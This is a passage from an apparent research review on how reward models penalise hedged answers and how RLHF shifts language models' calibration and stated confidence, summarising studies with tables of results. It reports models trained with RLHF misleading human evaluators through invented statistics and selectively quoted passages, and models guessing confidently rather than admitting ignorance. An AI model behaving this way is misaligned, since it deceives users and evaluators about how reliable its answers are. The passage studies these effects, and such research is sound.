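| Answer | Wording | Average points |
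|---|---|---|
| Right | Plain statement | +0.86 |
| Right | Hedge | +0.10 |
| Wrong | Hedge | −0.10 |
| Wrong | Plain statement | −0.86 |

The order would stay the same if players had to pay for each look-up, provided that a look-up cost less than a mistake.

When a chatbot should hedge depends on the size of the gaps between the scores as well as their order. Suppose a plain statement scores higher than a hedge by a when the answer is right, and lower by b when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability p, hedging raises its expected score only if (1 − p)b is greater than pa, which means that p is below b / (a + b). If the two gaps are equal, as they are in the table, hedging scores higher on average when the chatbot is right less than half the time. If b is three times a, the threshold rises to 75%. A reward model could therefore rank all four answers correctly and still train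 a chatbot to hedge too rarely or too often.

### Why the ranking requires knowledge of the answer

A reward model normally receives a question and an answer but no answer key, so it has to estimate whether the answer is right to follow the ranking.

A reward model that cannot tell whether 1869 or 1859 is the correct year has no basis for scoring the two plain answers differently, or the two hedged ones. A hedge must therefore change the reward by the same amount for both years, so it cannot lower the reward for the correct answer, 1869, and raise it for the wrong one, 1859. Training will set that amount to match the raters' average choice between hedged and plain answers.

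A reward model can learn to penalise hedges even when its raters are careful. In the earlier example, raters who preferred plain statements for right answers and hedges for wrong ones chose the plain statement 55% of the time, because 55% of the answers were right. A reward model that could not judge correctness would minimise its loss by subtracting ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, from the score of every hedged answer. If 90% of the answers were right, it would subtract 2.20. More accurate training answers would produce a larger penalty on hedges, including hedges on the remaining wrong answers. If raters also disliked hedges in general, the penalty would be larger still.

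A reward model that can partly predict which answers are right could do better. If it assigned probability p to an answer being right, training on the same raters' judgments would produce a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the plain statement and the hedge. The gap is positive when p is above 50% and negative when p is below. If a reward model uses these predictions when it scores hedges, its preference for plain statements should therefore weaken, and eventually reverse, on answers it rates as likely to be wrong, which can be tested.

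### An early test with capital cities

Zhou and colleagues' 2024 test could not check this, but it gave an early measurement of the penalty. They used reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. This is the older model listed as DeBERTa in Fein and colleagues' tests of length bias. The test had 183 question-response pairs. Each question asked for the capital of a country, and each response was a phrase such as "I think it's", drawn from 30 templates that language models often produce.

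| Wording | Average reward | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The average plain statement scored 5.88 higher than the average hedge, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a more than 99% chance that the plain statement is preferred. In the preference data used to train this reward model, raters chose hedged answers only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because the training data contained complete answers on many subjects, but the reward model seems to penalize hedging much more than the raters did.

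Length is unlikely to explain the penalty on hedges, since this reward model scores longer answers higher and hedges are usually longer than plain statements. The rewards also did not simply follow how certain the wording sounds to people. People relied on strengtheners slightly more than on plain statements, but the reward model scored strengtheners 3.21 lower. It may have scored short, direct wording higher in this setting and also penalised expressions of doubt.

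Zhou and colleagues found that hedges received a low average score. They did not compare right and wrong answers, so their results do not show whether the reward model would have scored a hedge higher on a wrong answer.

### High confidence attached to the worse answer

Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence in a study presented at ICLR 2025. They added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of each chosen and rejected answer in RewardBench. Low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high scores ran from 7 to 10. Before each question, they added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10, so that the reward model could interpret the number.

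They made four comparisons. One used the original answers with no confidence scores, to check that the reward model could recognise the better answer. Another reversed the desirable pattern by giving the chosen answer low confidence and the rejected answer high confidence. The other two compared an answer with itself, once with high confidence and once with low, first for chosen answers and then for rejected ones. The table shows how often three reward models preferred the first answer in each comparison, leaving out ties:

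| First answer | Second answer | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Rejected | 92.2% | 93.4% | 75.0% |
| Chosen, low confidence | Rejected, high confidence | 40.6% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Chosen, high confidence | Chosen, low confidence | 97.0% | 91.0% | 59.6% |
| Rejected, high confidence | Rejected, low confidence | 87.4% | 81.7% | 59.0% |

The Skywork model in this table is an earlier release than the ones Fein and colleagues tested. Tulu 2 is a chatbot trained with DPO, which makes it an implicit reward model.

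The figures in the last row should be low if rejected answers are wrong. Leng and colleagues tested 15 reward models, and all 15 usually scored the high-confidence version of the rejected answer higher, in 55% to 94% of comparisons. When the confidence scores were reversed, ten of the 15 scored the rejected answer above the chosen one in most pairs. A single added line could thus outweigh the differences in content, length and tone that these models otherwise used to identify the better answer.

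ArmoRM and Skywork responded somewhat to quality, since they preferred high confidence about ten percentage points more often on chosen answers than on rejected ones. For Tulu 2 the difference was less than one point, so its weaker preference for high confidence does not mean it was better at distinguishing when confidence was deserved.

Much of the effect came from the instruction about confidence. Leng and colleagues repeated the test without it, keeping only the added scores. ArmoRM's preference for the high-confidence version of rejected answers fell from 87% to 53%. Two of the 15 models preferred low confidence on rejected answers, and all 15 ranked the chosen answer first in most reversed pairs. The bias was still common, but confidence scores may not have much influence on a reward model without an instruction explaining what they mean.

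Another limitation is that a rejected answer may still be correct, since it only has to be worse than the chosen one. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to detail a car, and the rejected answer gives sensible advice on washing, polishing, waxing and vacuuming. Adding a confidence score of 2 out of 10 would not improve it. To avoid this problem in the training data they later assembled, the researchers left out ambiguous pairs, such as maths solutions that reach the same result in different ways. Preferring high confidence on rejected answers is therefore not always a mistake, although many rejected answers in RewardBench do contain real errors.

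### Hedged answers to questions with a known answer

Fein and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in 2026 by using questions with a single correct answer. They drew about 27,000 test questions from four benchmarks:

- GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the grade-school maths problems
- MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects
- PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers
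- BigBench, from which they used 18 varied multiple-choice tasks.

The plain version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The rest of the answer was identical. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, which a model that followed the ranking would always do:

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
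|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

The five reward models gave the plain wrong answer the higher score in 19 of the 20 results. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA. The newer models mostly penalised hedges more than DeBERTa did, even though they are much better at recognising correct answers.

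The penalty for hedging was often large enough that a wrong answer outscored a right one. When Fein and colleagues hedged only the right answer and compared it with an unhedged wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for the AllenAI model, and between 23.1 and 30.6 for the three Skywork models. On GSM8K-MC, every reward model scored the unhedged wrong answer above the hedged right one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the right answer higher in only 26.5% of these comparisons.

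DeBERTa's results also show how much the penalty depends on the test. If every pair had shown the average gap that Zhou and colleagues found, DeBERTa would almost always have scored the plain statement higher. In Fein and colleagues' test, it did so for 61% to 73% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used a wider range of phrases and much less complete responses, and either difference could have affected the scores.

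### Whether reward models use what they know

An inability to tell right answers from wrong ones could explain DeBERTa's results, since it performed close to chance on these tasks, but this is a poor explanation for the newer models' results. Fein and colleagues divided the questions by whether each reward model scored the plain right answer above the plain wrong one. They then measured how often the model scored the plain right answer above its hedged version.

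On questions that the reward model ranks incorrectly, it scores the right answer as if it were wrong. If it scored hedges on the same basis, it should prefer the hedged version of the right answer on those questions. A reward model that subtracted a fixed amount for every hedge would show the same preference on the questions it ranks correctly and the ones it ranks incorrectly.

| Reward model | MMLU, ranked correctly | MMLU, ranked incorrectly | PlausibleQA, ranked correctly | PlausibleQA, ranked incorrectly |
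|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64.1% | 48.6% | 71.1% | 55.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 82.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% | 78.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% | 82.3% | 84.6% | 23.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 87.2% |

The preference for plain statements was weaker in every case where the reward model had misjudged the answer, but it usually stayed far above 50%. On GSM8K-MC, the four newer models preferred the plain version more than 99% of the time whether or not they had misjudged the answer. Most of these reward models come closer to subtracting a fixed amount for hedging than to following the ranking. The clear exception is the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, whose preference reversed for misjudged answers, as it should.

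These percentages may understate how much the penalty varies. A reward model that subtracts five points for a hedge on one answer and one point on another will score the unhedged version higher both times. Comparing the reward differences would show whether the penalty shrinks when the model is less confident in the answer.

The hedge also adds seven words, and Fein and colleagues did not test a neutral or confident opening of the same length. Some of the newer models' penalty could therefore be for unnecessary words rather than hedging. DeBERTa's preference for length may have offset part of its penalty for hedging, which would help explain why its measured penalty was the smallest. But ordinary differences in length had little effect on the newer models' scores for GSM8K solutions, so seven extra words are unlikely to explain a preference of more than 99%.

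### Low, medium and high confidence labels

In a separate test, Fein and colleagues used short labels instead of a sentence. They added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the right answer and recorded which version received the highest reward. They used words rather than Leng and colleagues' 0-to-10 scale because some reward models favoured particular numbers.

For each question, they also recorded whether the reward model scored the right answer above all the wrong ones. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the preferred label and this success. A positive correlation means that the reward model tended to prefer higher confidence on questions where it scored the right answer highest.

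| Reward model | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |

Even the highest correlation is modest, but it shows that some reward models' preferences about confidence contain information about correctness. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation and also one of the largest penalties in the hedging test, so lack of knowledge cannot fully explain how it treats hedges. Its training data may have taught it to associate phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" with poor answers, while formal confidence labels may have been too unusual to carry that association.

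The correlation has the same weakness as AUROC, because it depends only on order. A reward model could prefer "high" on most questions it gets wrong, and the correlation could still be positive if it preferred "high" slightly more often on those it gets right. Fein and colleagues call this measure calibration, but it does not test whether a reward model favours the appropriate level of confidence. The measure also uses labels only on right answers, so it cannot directly show whether the reward model would prefer low confidence on a wrong answer.

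### Phrases between certainty and doubt

The tests mostly use strong expressions of doubt or confidence. Leng and colleagues left out scores from 4 to 6, and Fein and colleagues' hedge combines two expressions of doubt. Human readers make much finer distinctions. In Zhou and colleagues' game, the share of players who relied on an answer varied widely with its opening words:

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
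|---|---|
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly confident it's | 72% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |

Each figure comes from only 25 people, so small differences mean little. A well-calibrated chatbot would still need phrases from the middle of this range. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" may score "I'm fairly confident" quite differently.

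Tests of AI raters cover more phrases. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* used 20 common hedges, sampled according to how often language models produce them. The size of the penalty depended on the answers being rated. Hedging lowered Llama 3 8B's acceptance of right answers by 47 points when GPT-4 wrote them, but by only 26 points when Microsoft's search chatbot New Bing did. These raters had a reference answer, so the results do not transfer directly to reward models, but they suggest that testing one fixed phrase in one kind of answer gives an unreliable estimate of the penalty.

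### Longer answers and open questions

A test on expert subjects can still be unrealistic. MMLU includes questions on law and medicine, but each response that Fein and colleagues scored was a single sentence containing one of the listed options. An expert's answer usually makes several claims with different degrees of support. A longer answer about the Suez Canal might state the opening year plainly and hedge only the number of workers who died building it. A reward model should score that hedge favourably if the evidence for the number is poor, and penalise the same hedge on the opening year. Tests that place one hedge in front of the whole answer cannot show whether a reward model makes this distinction.

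The ordinary answers in RewardBench 2 provide some indirect evidence. Fein and colleagues used the projection method described earlier to remove the direction that represented hedging from the reward models' activations. In 257 cases, this changed which answer scored higher. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed by each answer from 1 to 10, without knowing which reward model had preferred it. The answers preferred before the change averaged 2.40, and those preferred afterwards averaged 3.29. The penalty can therefore affect choices between unedited answers on a range of subjects. These were only the cases in which the change altered the outcome, so they do not show how common the problem is. The ratings also do not measure whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

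The four-way ranking also doesn't work for questions with no settled answer, because it treats a hedge as something added to an answer that is already right or wrong. If historians disagree about the cause of an event, their disagreement is part of an accurate answer, and stating one cause without mentioning it is less accurate.

Nor should every reward model stop penalising hedges in long answers. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, deliberately penalises captions that contain too many uncertain phrases. Its reward comes from comparing the claims in different captions, and a policy might exploit the comparison by hedging everything. The method therefore changes the reward R to

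R × exp(−c × max(0, n − n_free)),

where n is the number of uncertain phrases and n_free is the number allowed without a penalty. The allowance grows with the length of the caption, since a detailed description gives more occasions for real doubt. With c set to 0.1, one phrase beyond the allowance reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

Unlike the penalties that Fein and colleagues measured on single sentences, this penalty doesn't apply to occasional hedges. But it counts every hedge, whether or not the doubt is justified. A caption of a blurred photograph could exceed its allowance because many details are unclear, and would lose the same share of its reward as an equally long caption that hedged just as often about obvious details.

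## How optimisation changes the uncertainty a model expresses

A reward model that scores hedges low may make a chatbot sound too sure, but the outcome also depends on how strongly training optimises for reward, how often the chatbot hedged beforehand, and whether the training prompts elicit wording that the reward model favours or penalises.

### How a small gap grows

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a plain statement to a hedged version of the same answer, and the reward model learns this preference exactly. The plain version then scores 0.41 higher. By the formula for the optimal policy, training changes the odds of plain wording to

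odds after training = odds before training × exp(0.41 / β).

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(4.1), or about 60. With β at 0.04, the value that Singhal and colleagues used, it is about 28,000. The final share of hedged answers also depends on the starting point. For β at 0.1:

| Hedged answers before training | Hedged answers at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 99% | 62% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
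| 10% | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that a hedge lowers the reward by 0.41 whether the answer is right or wrong, and that the two versions differ in nothing else that affects the reward. A fixed penalty is a fair approximation for several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, since these penalised hedges on right and wrong answers alike.

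A fixed penalty for hedging can make the remaining hedges better evidence of error, even as it removes most of them. Suppose a chatbot hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones before training. If training multiplies the odds of plain wording by 60, the chatbot hedges only about 6% of its wrong answers and 0.4% of its right ones. Hedges are then 15 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, up from four times. But if a reader treats hedged answers as low confidence and plain ones as high confidence, the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.53. Raising every confidence value leaves AUROC unchanged only if the answers keep their order, and here most right and wrong answers end up tied at high confidence.

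### Stated confidence before and after training

Leng and colleagues looked for this crowding in two pairs of existing models: Llama 3 8B before and after PPO, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models' confidence scores were more widely spread before preference training and mostly high afterwards.

Their own training runs give a less uniform picture. They started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and ran PPO twice with the same reward model. In the first run, none of the 20,480 training prompts asked for a confidence score. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. The table shows the ECE on six tests, along with accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every band:

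| Test | ECE before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence prompts | Implied confidence before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 87% | 89% | 99% |
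| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 91% | 91% | 100% |

In these results, ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues summarise it as harming calibration. ECE fell because the model's accuracy rose more than its confidence. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points and confidence by about one. On Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, ordinary PPO raised ECE on the first three tests, but by no more than 1.4 points.

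Adding confidence prompts had a clearer effect. ECE rose on five of the six tests, and the model gave itself close to the maximum score almost every time. AUROC fell from between 0.52 and 0.61 before PPO to between 0.50 and 0.52 after it. The reward model's preference for high scores seems to matter most when training produces scores, which ordinary PPO did not. An RLHF run from 2026, described in the next section, also left calibration unchanged when it had no length penalty.

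These were single runs, and the starting model already stated confidence of 87% or more on every test, so it had little room to become more confident. A model that began with a wider range of scores would test the amplification formula better.

### Hedges before and after training

Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison for wording, counting the hedges and strengtheners in models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Most of the prompts asked the model to show how certain it was. They compared three GPT-3 models, which were a base model (davinci), an instruction-tuned one (text-davinci-002) and one trained with RLHF (text-davinci-003), and also compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions. The base and instruction-tuned models produced more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models produced more strengtheners.

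The reversal between the second and third GPT-3 models suggests that RLHF is the cause, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two releases. The Llama 2 comparison is weaker evidence about RLHF specifically, because the chat versions also went through instruction tuning.

The prompts may explain why strengtheners rose even though the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored plain statements highest and hedges lowest. When a prompt requires a model to say how certain it is, a plain statement no longer complies, so the model must use a strengthener or a hedge. Without such a prompt, the nine chat and instruction models in the study's main experiment mostly gave plain statements, and only about 5% of their answers expressed any certainty or doubt. This is what one would expect if training favoured plain statements most and hedges least. It is only a consistency check,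 however, because OpenAI and Meta did not use that reward model to train these chatbots.

### Token probabilities and the limits of temperature

The earliest evidence that RLHF affects calibration came from token probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct, but afterwards the match was visibly worse.

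*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had found the same problem in a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless, along with a simple fix. Language models compute a score for each possible token and convert the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by a "temperature" above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With two options, for example, a temperature of 2.5 turns 98% into 83%. That same temperature largely fixed the chatbot's calibration on several separate tests.

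The formula for the optimal policy suggests why this worked. Suppose the reward for a one-token answer rises in proportion to the log of its probability under the reference policy, so that r = c × ln π_ref. The optimal policy is then

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + c/β),

and a temperature of 1 + c/β restores the original probabilities exactly. A reward for correctness could behave roughly like this, because the answers that a calibrated model considers likelier are also right more often. A reward for confident wording does not, since it depends on something other than the probability of the answer. Temperature is also a weak remedy for missing hedges. If one token decides between plain and hedged wording, a temperature of 2.5 reduces odds of 60 to 1 only to about 5 to 1, while making every other word choice more random.

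*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature could not undo. Later work offers some support. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the best single temperature cut a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, leaving more than half of it. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that predicting a separate temperature for each token improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods, which suggests that RLHF does not sharpen all predictions equally.

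### Overconfidence without a bias against hedges

Token probabilities can become overconfident even if the reward model does not favour any particular wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues explain this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) by comparing what different training methods reward. Pretraining and instruction tuning minimise cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, so training pushes the model's confidence towards its accuracy.

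Reward maximisation removes a model's reason to give each answer as often as it is likely to be right. If a question has two possible answers, with 60% and 40% chances of being right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always gives the likelier answer gets 0.60. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time, even though the reward is perfectly accurate and does not depend on phrasing. A KL penalty weakens this effect but does not reverse it.

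To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

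Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, so in this model family preference training harmed calibration more than instruction tuning did. The direction of the error varied among post-trained models. Instruction models that worked through GSM8K problems step by step were underconfident by this measure, because their most common answer was almost always right but many individual attempts reached a different one.

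If this explanation is right, overconfident token probabilities after RLHF could come from optimising for reward in general, so they are poor evidence that reward models penalise hedges. The hedge counts and Leng and colleagues' second PPO run are more relevant because they concern what the model wrote.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested another possible cause, the chat format itself. A chat template marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, and earlier studies had applied it only to the post-trained models. The researchers gave MMLU questions to six open-weight models in three conditions:

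| Condition | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained model without the chat template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained model with the chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Most of the loss of calibration therefore came from post-training, and the template added a little more. The loss varied widely between models. Without the template, post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.057 to 0.080 and that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384. These results don't show whether RLHF caused the loss, because the post-trained models had gone through instruction tuning as well as later stages.

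When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, even the base models were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39. The post-trained models reached 0.61 with the template. These values are not comparable with those in the table. The models had to rate all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so a habit of stating high confidence raised the ECE especially sharply.

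The post-trained models also rated an answer as more likely to be right when it appeared to be their own. The researchers presented the same answer either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the models how likely it was to be right. Confidence in the assistant's version was higher by an average of 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage, and by 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. Each question had four options and only one was correct, so the four ratings should have added up to 100%. When the options were presented as the assistant's replies, the average totals ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

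A model that only flattered users would have shown the opposite pattern. But the experiment relies on a chat format that base models have not learned, so it does not show which stage of training produced the gap.

### Calibrated numbers and uncalibrated sentences

After RLHF, a model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's token probabilities. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, however, asking for a confidence level and then applying a temperature correction generally gave better calibration than the models' probabilities, often cutting expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half. Some information about reliability therefore remained after training, and prompting could elicit it.

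*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that has 70% internal confidence in its answer to each of 50 questions, gets 35 right, and words every reply as "The answer is X". Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but its wording gives readers no warning of the 15 errors.

RLHF can make a model more accurate while making its confidence less reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and that the gap became large after RLHF. DeVilling also argues, in a philosophical essay that reports no experiments, that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth because its reward measures only user satisfaction. This overstates the problem, because raters notice some false statements and the reward model learns from their choices.

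### More convincing without being more correct

Removing hedges is only one way to make a wrong answer more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF improves answers or only people's opinion of them. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote short programs.

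For the reading task, the researchers trained with two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate what their evaluators usually checked. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

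| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers accepted, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. They were no less careful than before, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

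In Wen and colleagues' examples, a model before training might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selected fragments of the passage. These examples suggest that the wrong arguments became more convincing in ways other than hedging less, though Wen and colleagues did not count hedges or ask the models for confidence scores. A reward model could encourage such arguments even if it treated hedges perfectly, since Wang and colleagues measured higher scores for invented details.

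The researchers also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which points to the original reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause of the problem. The time limits probably made the problem look larger than it would be for readers who could check everything, but they are realistic for preference data, since raters seldom study a long passage before choosing between two answers.

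### Guessing when a test gives no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests. They argue that errors start before RLHF, because a base model cannot learn an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from a pattern in other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but most benchmarks penalise that.

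If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, right-or-wrong grading gives that guess 0.3 points on average and gives "I don't know" zero. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses scores 30 points and makes 70 false statements. An otherwise identical model that admits ignorance makes no false statements but scores zero, so it ranks lower. Guessing still scores better on average when the chance of being right is only 1%, because wrong answers lose no points.

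Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores answers from 1 to 10. Under its scoring instructions, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer with invented facts.

Developers use benchmarks to decide which version of a model to release, but benchmarks do not train the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can apply the same incentive directly, without a human rater or learned reward model, by making the test score the reward. If the model cannot tell which of its guesses will succeed, guessing earns 0.3 more than abstaining on average. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(3), or about 20.

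The argument explains guessing better than it explains confident wording. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "I think it's 1869" the same score as "It's 1869", so it doesn't favour removing the hedge, whereas a reward model that penalises hedges does. Preference training may also discourage abstention, since refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect on quality scores in Hosking and colleagues' study. The two causes can therefore operate together, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

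Kalai and colleagues prove mathematically that the incentive exists, but they did not measure its effect by training the same model under two grading schemes. That experiment would also be a natural way to test their remedy, a stated penalty for wrong answers (covered in a later section).

### What a guess rate can show

Kalai and colleagues point out that a chatbot need not guess, because a simple system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. To measure how often a real chatbot guesses, a tester can take the factual questions it fails to answer correctly and calculate the share it answered wrongly rather than declined to answer.

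A difference in this guess rate between two companies' chatbots would not measure bias in their reward models. Each company chooses its own pretraining data, preference data, verifiable rewards and examples of when to decline, and outsiders cannot change one of these while keeping the rest fixed.

The guess rate also depends on how much a model knows. Suppose two models each answer 12 of 100 questions wrongly. One answers 80 correctly and declines 8, while the other answers 40 correctly and declines 48. Their guess rates are 12/20, or 60%, and 12/60, or 20%. The more knowledgeable model's guess rate is three times as high, even though both models gave the same number of wrong answers.

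The guess rate also doesn't measure hedging, because it counts a guess whether the chatbot labels it as one or states it as fact. To isolate the effect of a reward model, a developer would have to train the same starting model twice, changing only how the reward model scores expressions of doubt, and then compare the guess rate and the wording of the guesses.

### What developers say they want

Developers do not ask for unqualified confidence in their published rules. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a document on how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst: confident right answer, hedged right answer, no answer, hedged wrong answer, confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues propose the same order for reward models, but without "no answer". Right-or-wrong grading departs from the *Model Spec*'s order because it gives "no answer" the same score as a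 wrong answer, hedged or not. In a later version (2025), OpenAI advises models to mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

In its constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic likewise asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks for answers that are thorough but efficient, without redundant text.

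These documents state goals, and a company's reward models may not match them. The goals are also hard to turn into a reward. Whether a caveat is needless depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much an error would harm the user. A token count measures neither, so a reward that just favours shorter answers penalises a useful warning as much as padding of the same length.

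## What happens to confidence when length is penalised

### Why doubt takes words

Expressing doubt usually makes an answer longer. The hedged sentence about the Suez Canal is six words, or about eight tokens, longer than the plain one. A length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would therefore lower the hedged sentence's score by 0.64 points more than the plain one's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that turns an even preference into a 65% preference for the plain sentence. If the reward model also scores hedges low, the two effects add up.

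Language models may also write more when they are unsure, even if they don't hedge. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were no more than three tokens long, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Any answer longer than three tokens counted as verbose. All 14 models gave verbose answers on all five datasets. Llama 3 70B did so least often, 13.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for GPT-4 and 74.2% for Mistral 7B.

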